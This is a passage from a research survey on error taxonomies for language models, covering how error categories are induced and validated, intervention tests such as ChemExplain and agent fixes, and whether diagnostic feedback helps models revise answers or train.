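Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers, roughly a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. They produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories. The most common were missing required elements (15.6% of errors), misinterpreted specifications (11.5%) and logical reasoning errors (9.1%).

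The reported coverage is 95.2%. The counts behind it are slightly inconsistent, with one error under "Other" in the text but 0.8%, or about 56 errors, in a table. This discrepancy is too small to matter much, but a more important limitation is that the categories came from the same errors used to measure their coverage, and a category as broad as "logical reasoning error" can include many different mistakes.

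A stricter test is to collect error descriptions from judges who haven't seen the list. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) did this for models' explanations of security flaws in code. Three judges used their own words to describe the errors in 3,000 explanations. They produced 324 distinct labels, 313 of which fitted the study's eight classes.

To measure accuracy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed another model an error with two labels, the assigned one and a random alternative from the list. The model chose the assigned label 92% of the time. Picking at random would score 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to rule out. Suppose the model always picks a correct label and picks at random when neither label fits. A score of 92% would then mean 16% of the assigned labels were wrong, and the share would be higher if wrong labels usually looked more plausible than random ones.

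The researchers also rebuilt the list under different conditions. With a larger sample and reworded prompts, the new list matched 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, it matched only 52% and had no counterpart for factual errors or irrelevant content. They matched the categories by hand and counted loose matches, such as "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error".

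Labels for individual answers were even less stable. The researchers reworded the prompt for step 2 and compared the new labels with the old ones. In 25 of 100 cases they checked by hand, the two labels were for different errors. They suggest this may be because one mistake can reflect several underlying problems. For example, a false statement about biology can be both a factual error and a confusion of two molecules' roles. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the label for a particular answer is weak evidence of what went wrong.

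### Rediscovering the categories with another model

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used automatic rules to sort failures into six types. The automatic labels matched the final human labels in only 154 of 300 cases (a kappa of 0.355), and the paper warns against treating the automatic labels as the true cause of each failure.

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), 50.1% of failures fell into more than one category, a greater overlap than among VIABLE's twelve types. Independent raters did not reproduce a model judge's labels for individual failures, and trying other judges did not solve the problem. The study also describes a benchmark defect that had looked like a weakness in the models.

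Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested in *GRACE* whether a different model would lead to the same list of error categories. Their benchmark covers ten models' step-by-step reasoning from supplied documents. First, Qwen3.5-27B criticized the steps in its own words and flagged more than 30,000 as unfaithful to the documents. Software grouped most of the criticisms by meaning into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories. Four concern grounding (whether a claim matches the documents), and four concern inference.

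They then had Gemma-4-31B criticize the same steps and assigned each criticism to the nearest existing cluster. Separately, they reran the discovery process from scratch with Gemma instead of Qwen. The table gives each category's share of the errors in its group.

| Category | What the step does | Qwen | Gemma, existing clusters | Gemma, new clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounding** | | | | |
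| Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that no document supports | 39.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Confusion | Attaches a fact to the wrong person or thing | 47.2% | 44.2% | 38.5% |
| Evidence neglect | Overlooks information that is present | 6.9% | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction | Contradicts an explicit statement | 5.4% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| **Inference** | | | | |
| Rule violation | Breaks a stated condition | 27.4% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
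| Reversed reasoning | Swaps cause and effect, or premise and conclusion | 25.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the premises support | 23.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong argument reading | Mistakes what the passage argues | 21.7% | 25.7% | 29.1% |

Sorting criticisms into the existing clusters could not have revealed a ninth category, because the method assigned every criticism to a cluster, however poor the fit. But the criticisms were close to the cluster centres, with an average similarity of 0.849, where 1 means identical direction.

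The rerun is better evidence, since new clusters could have required a new category. None did, and all eight categories reappeared. But people again merged the clusters, and their choices affected the result. For example, they placed a cluster that Gemma had named "False Negative Context Claim" under wrong argument reading, where it accounts for 18.8 of the 29.1 percentage points, although the name sounds more like evidence neglect. In a stronger test, people who had never seen the original eight categories would merge the clusters.

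The categories' shares were less stable than the list of categories. Reversed reasoning's share fell from 25.7% to 13.3% when Gemma wrote the criticisms, and was 16.7% in the rerun. In Pham and colleagues' figures, it drops from second place to last among the inference categories, although they write that the ranking stayed the same. A developer who relied on Qwen's criticisms would see reversed reasoning as one of the main problems, while one who relied on Gemma's would probably work on something else first.

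Human annotators agreed fairly well when they applied the finished categories to a separate test set, with a kappa of 0.75, but their agreement doesn't establish that the labelled errors caused wrong answers. On the same test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

### Removing the supposed cause

The clearest intervention test comes from chemistry. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked models why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does. Each question shows a chemical structure, describes an observed effect and offers four explanations, each based on a different visible feature. The model must choose the feature mainly responsible for the effect.

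A chemist read three models' reasoning on 600 questions and sorted their 850 wrong answers into three types:

- In a perception error, the model misreads or overlooks part of the structure.
- In a knowledge gap, it sees the features but lacks the chemistry that links them to the effect.
- In an attribution error, it has both but picks the wrong feature as the main cause.

Three other experts sorted the same answers independently and assigned the same type in 96.5% of cases.

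If these labels name causes, giving the model a description of the structure should correct perception errors, and giving it an explanation of the chemistry should correct knowledge gaps. Chen and colleagues tested this on wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the structure descriptions without seeing the correct answers, and two experts checked the descriptions. The chemical explanations covered all four answer options in similar detail without ranking them.

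The researchers also reran the original prompt, because a model may get a question right on a second attempt without any help. They ran every question three times under each condition and took the majority answer. The table shows the percentage of originally wrong answers that became correct. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the rerun.

| Model | Error type | Questions | Rerun | Structure described | Chemistry explained | Both |
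|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Perception | 10 | 20.0% | 80.0%* | 20.0% | 90.0%* |
| GPT-5.4 | Knowledge | 30 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 70.0%* | 76.7%* |
| GPT-5.4 | Attribution | 100 | 14.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Perception | 60 | 15.0% | 70.0%* | 16.7% | 76.7%* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Knowledge | 90 | 13.3% | 17.8% | 65.6%* | 71.1%* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attribution | 150 | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

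The matching information raised correction rates by 52 to 60 percentage points, while the other kind made little difference. This contrast is the main evidence that the perception and knowledge labels name causes. If any extra text had helped, either kind of information would have corrected both types of error. On 100 control questions that both models had originally answered correctly, accuracy stayed within one point of the rerun.

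The significance test, an exact McNemar test, uses only questions whose result differs between two conditions. Let $b$ be the number that only the added information gets right, and $c$ the number that only the rerun gets right. If the information had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, so the two-sided p-value when $b > c$ is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

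For GPT-5.4's perception errors, describing the structure gave $b = 6$ and $c = 0$, so $p = 2/64 \approx 0.031$. This result is fragile, because $p$ would have been 0.22 if one of the six differences had gone the other way. Qwen's result is much firmer, with $b = 35$, $c = 2$ and $p < 0.001$. For knowledge gaps, explaining the chemistry gave $p < 0.001$ for both models.

The error counts for all three models and all three error types are multiples of ten. That would be very unlikely unless someone had rounded the counts or selected the cases, so a replication would be valuable.

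### What attribution errors have in common

Attribution errors largely persisted, even with both kinds of information (smallest p = 0.21). The samples are large enough to rule out a big effect. For GPT-5.4, an approximate 95% interval for the gain from both kinds of information is −3 to 13 percentage points, far below the gains for the other error types.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these errors come from misjudging which feature matters most, but no condition in their test removed that supposed cause. The test shows that the supplied descriptions and explanations weren't enough to fix these errors, so attribution is a category for the errors that remained.

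Missing knowledge could still contribute to the problem. In one published example, GPT-5.4 considered the correct explanation, a pair of hydrogen bonds, but dismissed them as too weak. According to calculations in the source paper, they were decisive in that molecule. A chemist could call this a failure to weigh the features properly or ignorance of how strong those bonds are. The supplied chemistry could not show which description was right, because the researchers had deliberately left out any ranking of the options.

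A human expert's results also suggest that attribution depends on specialist knowledge. The expert correctly answered 60 of the 100 questions on which GPT-5.4 made attribution errors. Of the 40 he missed, 30 were outside his field. Across all 600 questions, he scored 94.1% within his field and 42.3% outside it.

The researchers tried a prompt aimed at attribution, which told models to find evidence in the picture for every option before choosing. It raised the overall accuracy of three open models by 3.1 to 5.3 points. The experiment would directly test the category if the results showed which types of error the prompt corrected, but they give only overall accuracy.

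### Interventions on agents

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues ran a similar test on AI agents in December 2026. Before looking at how any fix had performed, they labelled each failure and matched each type of failure to a fix. They then compared the matched fix with the average of the other fixes.

| Failure type | Matched fix | Extra success over the other fixes (95% interval) |
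|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a failed tool call | Software that reports errors and allows retries | 9.6 points (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Capability, such as a missing fact | A stronger model | 64.5 points (58.7 to 70.2) |
| Procedural, such as a skipped check | Written instructions for the task | 3.8 points (−5.7 to 14.5) |

The procedural label did not reliably predict what would help. The label may have been wrong, or the instructions may have been poor, and a failed intervention is not enough to tell which.

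A successful fix can also mislead. Switching to a stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, including execution failures, but that doesn't show that a lack of capability caused them all. As Jin and colleagues point out, switching models replaces the agent instead of repairing it. Among the fixes that kept the same model, better error handling rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best fix.

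*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. This rule needs a baseline, like the rerun in ChemExplain, because a run can succeed by chance. If an irrelevant change had a 14% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 36% of the time.

Restarting an agent partway through a task can also introduce unintended differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a scripted agent from 24 saved states in a simulation where tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 of the 24 cases, the restored run differed from the original with no intervention, because the saved state omitted the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed every difference. Unless researchers check that a restart without changes reproduces the original run,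 they could mistake a faulty restart for the effect of an intervention.

### Fixed lists and induced lists

A fixed list of error categories makes it possible to compare models over time, since separate lists would give no common count. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the ErrorAtlas categories to compare Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that Pro made far fewer computation errors. A fair comparison must also keep the same judge and prompt, because in GRACE the share of reversed reasoning halved when only the model writing the criticisms changed.

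Fixed lists can also miss errors that their designers didn't expect. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written code, started from an existing taxonomy and had to revise it because it had no category for forgetting to import a required library, a recurring error in the study's data, or for errors specific to the programming language Rust. VIABLE's list also has no type for misunderstanding a clear question, although the closest category in ErrorAtlas is that taxonomy's second most common.

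An induced list of categories fits current errors better and can match expert judgment about broad areas of failure. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), labels based on induced categories agreed with experts' labels at a kappa of 0.725 when compared only on those broad areas. But the list depends on the sample, the model and the instructions. For instance, ErrorMap's prompt sets a maximum number of categories, so the total of 17 is partly the researchers' choice.

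*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that researchers' categories are only a rough guide to the underlying failures, and that one fix usually addresses several categories. A detailed list may therefore help developers track errors even if they need a shorter one to decide what to fix.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed list for routine comparisons, periodically running discovery again on new failures, and revising the list when the new categories no longer match it. If they also relabel stored answers from older models, a change in the list won't look like a change in the models. This is practical with an automated method, since building ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 model calls and three hours.

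## Whether naming the error helps to correct the answer

The main practical argument for an error taxonomy is that a model or developer can repair a named error, whereas losing a pairwise comparison doesn't show what to change. The chemistry experiment in ChemExplain supports part of this argument, but its researchers supplied the missing information itself. A model correcting an answer usually gets only a label or a short criticism, and the criticism may be wrong.

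### A judge that works in stages

The best unaided judge named barely half of VIABLE's planted errors, so Zhao and colleagues built VIA-Judge-Agent, which runs an existing judge through a fixed procedure without retraining it.

1. The judge reads the text alone and checks it for redundancy and truncation.
2. Separate software extracts evidence from the video. It detects objects, estimates their depth, locates them in three dimensions and tracks them over time.
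3. The judge uses this evidence to check for errors in perception, reasoning and action, with a confidence score for each verdict.
4. The system returns the two error types with the highest confidence.

The researchers tested the system on a fifth of the benchmark. The averages below weight each video source by its number of answers.

| Judge and task | Alone, full benchmark | Alone, one-fifth sample | With VIA-Judge-Agent, same sample |
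|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, single error | 24.6% | 24.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, both of two errors | 3.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4, single error | 52.6% | 51.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, both of two errors | 20.6% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

Accuracy on single errors rose by an average of 4.6 points when the error was named. GPT-5.4 gained more on pairs of errors, 5.8 points, but that gain is doubtful because its unaided score was 15.7% on the sample and 20.6% on the full benchmark. The sample has more than 24,000 answers, so the difference is too large to be chance. Qwen's scores were nearly the same on both, so the sample doesn't seem unusually hard, and GPT-5.4 may have run under different settings. Measured against its full-benchmark score, GPT-5.4's gain is only 0.9 points.

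The scoring rule may also favour the system because it allows two guesses. The system uses both by returning two error types, but a plain judge doesn't have to.

In a smaller test with Qwen, on 1,000 answers per video source, the full system scored 29.8%. It scored 25.9% without the visual tools and 21.1% without the staged workflow. Plain Qwen, which has neither, scored about 25% on the larger sample. The visual evidence seems to have lowered the score when the judge had no procedure for using it, and the procedure alone seems to have helped very little. A list of positions and depths may hurt a small model's judgments more than it helps unless the model is also given the question each one answers.

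Fine-tuning Qwen on labelled errors barely changed its accuracy on single errors and often lowered its accuracy on pairs, for example from 2.75% to 2.15% on the blind users' footage. The staged system did better, but it takes 64 to 124 seconds per answer, compared with 13.5 for the plain judge, mostly because of the visual tools. The one-fifth sample would take about 167 hours with the plain judge and 790 to 1,530 hours with the staged system. A developer testing an assistant might accept those times, but the system is far too slow to check advice for a pedestrian waiting at a kerb.

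### Rewriting answers with the judge's feedback

Zhao and colleagues then used the judges' feedback to generate new answers and measured how closely these matched the references. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The initial answers scored 0.058 on ROUGE-L. Feedback from Qwen alone raised the score to 0.071, and feedback from Qwen with VIA-Judge-Agent raised it to 0.080. With GPT-5.4 in place of Qwen, the scores were 0.074 and 0.087.

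Feedback from the plain judges produced more than half of each improvement, although plain Qwen misses about three-quarters of planted errors. Some of the benefit may come simply from having a second attempt, but the published comparison doesn't include answers revised without feedback, so we can't tell how much.

The two researchers who had audited the planted errors also compared the new answers with the initial ones on 100 examples from each video source. The new answers won more often with feedback from VIA-Judge-Agent than with feedback from the plain judge, by 27 percentage points on the blind users' footage, 15 on the tabletop clips and 3 on the walking clips. With samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of up to about 14 points, so the evidence is weakest for walking, where a mistake is most dangerous.

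In a pilot study, two blind or low-vision people each compared 20 pairs of new answers over voice calls, without knowing which feedback had produced which answer. They preferred the answer based on VIA-Judge-Agent's feedback in 27 of the 40 comparisons (67.5%) and the one based on the plain judge's in 7 (17.5%), and called the other 6 ties. This is a clear preference, but it comes from only two people.

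Participants judged how clear, helpful, actionable and safe the answers seemed, but the study did not ask them to check the answers against the video. They could have preferred a clear, confident answer that put a bollard on the wrong side. The evidence that diagnosis helps users comes from pairwise preference, so it has the same weaknesses as that method.

The experiment also doesn't compare diagnosis with preference, because both kinds of feedback were diagnoses, one more accurate than the other. A direct test would have the model revise the same answers under three conditions: when told only that its answer lost, when also shown the winning answer, and when told what the error was. The second condition matters because the winning answer may contain the correction.

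### Asking about the step that failed

The closest available test of a bare verdict comes from ordinary questions about images. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, present ATOM, in which a judge writes out a model solution and splits it into three to five atomic criteria tied to what the image shows. Each criterion consists of a question, its correct answer and a weight. The judge scores a response from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the overall score is the weighted average

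$$S = \frac{\sum_t w_t s_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

One example shows textbook diagrams of biomes and asks what a boreal forest would become with heavy rainfall and higher temperatures. The criteria are to identify the starting biome (weight 2), work out the direction of change (2), predict a temperate forest (5) and rule out the other options (1). A response that scored 5 on the first two and 1 on the others would get $(10 + 10 + 5 + 1)/10 = 2.6$. A reader can tell from the overall score that the response is poor, and from the criterion scores that it went wrong at the prediction.

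To test whether naming the error helps, Xu and colleagues gave each of five models another attempt at the questions it had answered incorrectly, under three conditions. In the first, they told the model only that its answer was wrong. In the second, they gave it the questions from the criteria it had failed, without the answers. In the third, they gave it a hint from another model that had passed the criterion.

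| Model | Told it was wrong | Given its failed criteria | Given another model's hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.1% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 7.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 13.1% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 5.3% | 22.8% | 27.4% |

When InternVL3.5 was given only the criteria it had failed, it corrected 31.0% of its failures, 18 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Three other models gained about as much from the criteria. The paper's headline claim is that models can correct up to 39.95% of their failures "autonomously", but InternVL3.5 reached that figure with hints from another model.

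A preference verdict would probably help a model even less than being told "wrong", since a correct answer can still lose a comparison. The results therefore support the claim that specific feedback is more useful than a bare verdict, but it is less clear that naming the fault caused the improvement. The criteria come from a worked solution, so a criterion about which direction of climate change applies also tells the model what step to take. Giving models the criteria they had already passed would show how much of the gain comes from this outline of the solution.

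ATOM's judge also uses a reference answer, which a deployed assistant doesn't have. Because Xu and colleagues retested only wrong answers, the results don't show how often such feedback would make a correct answer wrong.

The criteria also made the judge better at choosing between answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, ATOM matched human verdicts of win, tie or loss 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% when the judge wrote a solution but didn't split it into criteria.

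### Error lists compared with scores

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FINEST*, compared several kinds of feedback on answers to sensitive questions in Korean. Their taxonomy has ten error types in three categories: content (such as ignoring other opinions), logic (such as a missing step) and appropriateness (such as not answering the question). GPT-4o revised 3,000 answers in four ways:

- With no guidance, it simply tried to improve the answer.
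- With the taxonomy alone, it saw the definitions of the error types but no evaluation of the answer.
- With error-based feedback, it also received a list of faulty sentences, each with an error type and an explanation.
- With score-based feedback, it received the taxonomy, a score from 1 to 7 for each category and a written justification.

The table shows how much each method reduced the share of sentences with errors, relative to the original answers.

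| Guidance for the revision | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Taxonomy alone | 34.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Error-based feedback | 38.2% | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Score-based feedback | 29.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

Scores with justifications did better than named errors in two of the three categories, but the justifications often name the error too. For an answer about whether Koreans view homosexuality negatively, the justification for a score of 3 was that the response never clearly described current attitudes. The error-based feedback labelled the same fault "unresponsive". The experiment therefore compared two forms of diagnosis and had no condition that gave only a score.

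For content, giving GPT-4o only the taxonomy's definitions achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in errors that error-based feedback did. Descriptions of the errors to avoid apparently helped more than identifying the faulty sentences. For logic and appropriateness, the definitions alone helped less than no guidance, so the specific feedback seems to have mattered more for those errors.

These figures depend heavily on GPT-4o, which diagnosed the original answers, revised them and then evaluated the revisions by the same taxonomy. Human annotators provide a partial check. They preferred the score-based revision to the original in 88% of 150 pairs, but they did not compare the four methods with each other, so their votes don't show whether the diagnosis caused the improvement.

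### Diagnosing and repairing the same fault

If naming an error helps to correct it, a model should repair the faults it diagnoses correctly more often than those it doesn't. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the visual design of web pages. It used 13 rules to plant faults such as uneven spacing or clashing colours in 660 cases. A model was first shown the original and damaged pages, and had to pick out the damaged one, name the affected aspects of the design and mark the faulty regions. It then received the damaged page's code and its own diagnosis, and had to write a repair. Software checked whether the repair removed every planted fault, kept the content and did no serious damage elsewhere.

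The researchers measured the association between diagnosis and repair with the phi coefficient, which can be written as

$$\phi = (r_1 - r_0)\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{r(1-r)}},$$

where $r_1$ is the repair rate after a correct diagnosis, $r_0$ the rate after an incorrect one, $r$ the overall repair rate and $d$ the share of cases with a correct diagnosis. It is 0 when $r_1$ and $r_0$ are equal. A diagnosis counts as correct here if it picks the damaged page and names exactly the right aspects, even if it marks the wrong region. The second column of the table also requires the right regions.

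| Model | Complete diagnosis, with regions | Successful repair | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.7% | 75.6% | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 65.5% | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15.2% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.4% | 54.7% | 0.30 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 4.1% | 45.0% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.9% | 34.2% | 0.07 |

If Kimi-K3 had diagnosed half the cases correctly, a phi of 0.44 would mean that it repaired 79% of those cases and 36% of the rest. Diagnosis and repair are linked, but only loosely. Grok 4.6 repaired 70% of the pages but gave a complete diagnosis for only 2.9%.

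A model can find some faults in the code without seeing the page. When Deng and colleagues removed the screenshot but kept the diagnosis and the code, Kimi-K3's repair rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-Max relied on the screenshot much more, and its rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

An obvious fault is easier both to name and to fix, so a correlation between diagnosis and repair can't show that diagnosis helps. Three models therefore attempted the repairs with and without their own diagnosis. Including a correct diagnosis raised the repair rate by 8.7 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 24.2 for Qwen3.8-Max and 17.2 for Kimi-K3. When the diagnosis was wrong, the benefit was much smaller and varied by model, and Kimi-K3's repair rate fell by 17.5 points.

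This is the most direct evidence that a correct diagnosis helps with the repair, since each comparison uses the same pages. It also shows what a wrong one can cost. If a share $q$ of Kimi-K3's diagnoses is correct, including them changes its repair rate by

$$17.2q - 17.5(1-q)$$

points, which is positive only if $q$ is above about 0.50. A diagnosis that is wrong more often than right would do more harm than good. The threshold will differ for other models and tasks, and inaccurate feedback from plain Qwen did no obvious harm in Zhao and colleagues' rewriting test.

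In AUV-Bench, the same model diagnoses the fault and repairs it, so a poor repair may reflect weak coding rather than a poor diagnosis. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the same repair agent for every model. Eight models explored working web pages and reported usability problems, and Claude Code edited the pages according to each report. Average scores rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, so the best and worst models' reports differed by only 0.08 points. These averages don't show how much Claude Code would have improved the pages without a report. GPT-5.4-Mini, one of the eight models tested, also did the scoring.

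### Training on marked errors and on preferences

Feedback can also be used to train the model to make fewer errors. Fine-grained RLHF, a method from 2023, gives separate rewards for parts of an answer instead of a single reward for the whole. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) compared training on marked errors with training on preferences, using the same data for both.

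The data came from WMT's 2020 and 2021 evaluations, where professional translators had marked errors under the MQM framework. It included about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations, with roughly ten versions of each source text. For the preference method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the researchers added up each translation's penalty points and treated the version with the lower total as the winner. DPO then trained the model to favour winners over losers, using the annotations only to decide which translation was better.

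Their own method, Training with Annotations, also uses the location of each error. For every passage marked as an error, the model incurs the loss

$$-|w|\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole passage and $|w|$ is the MQM weight for the error's severity. The loss grows as the model becomes more likely to repeat the error. The model learns the words before the first error as good examples and ignores unmarked words after it, because they continue a sentence that has already gone wrong.

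Treating the passage as a unit lets the model learn which part of it to avoid. Suppose a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity", and the model writes "disguise" in two pieces, "dis" and "guise". The model should learn not to start the word there, but it doesn't need to unlearn that "guise" follows "dis".

On two automatic measures of quality, Training with Annotations significantly outperformed every alternative in English–German, including DPO. In Chinese–English it was always in the top group, though some of the alternatives may have been too. The comparison with DPO does not fully isolate the effect of marking errors, because the new method also trains on correct words as examples to imitate. But another alternative, which applied a similar penalty to the whole of any translation with an error, also did worse in English–German. This suggests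 that knowing the errors' locations helped.

The method uses the location and severity of each error but barely uses its category. A major accuracy error and a major style error carry the same penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for marking errors than for naming them. Zhang and colleagues used a small translation model with 602 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current language models.

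More recent studies tend to compare preferences with numerical scores instead. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two reward models covering the same visual qualities, one trained on scores for individual images and the other on choices between two images. The developers adopted the scores, arguing that a choice records only which image is better, not how good either one is. The wider evidence is mixed. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), training on pairs worked better for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better in Atari games.

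Two studies of judges are more relevant to this question. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts improved its choices. This shows that adding reasons to preferences helps, but not that replacing preferences with error labels would. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on VIABLE's error labels first and on preferences afterwards, so their results don't show what preferences alone would have achieved. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same current model on the same answers, one with error labels and the other with preferences.
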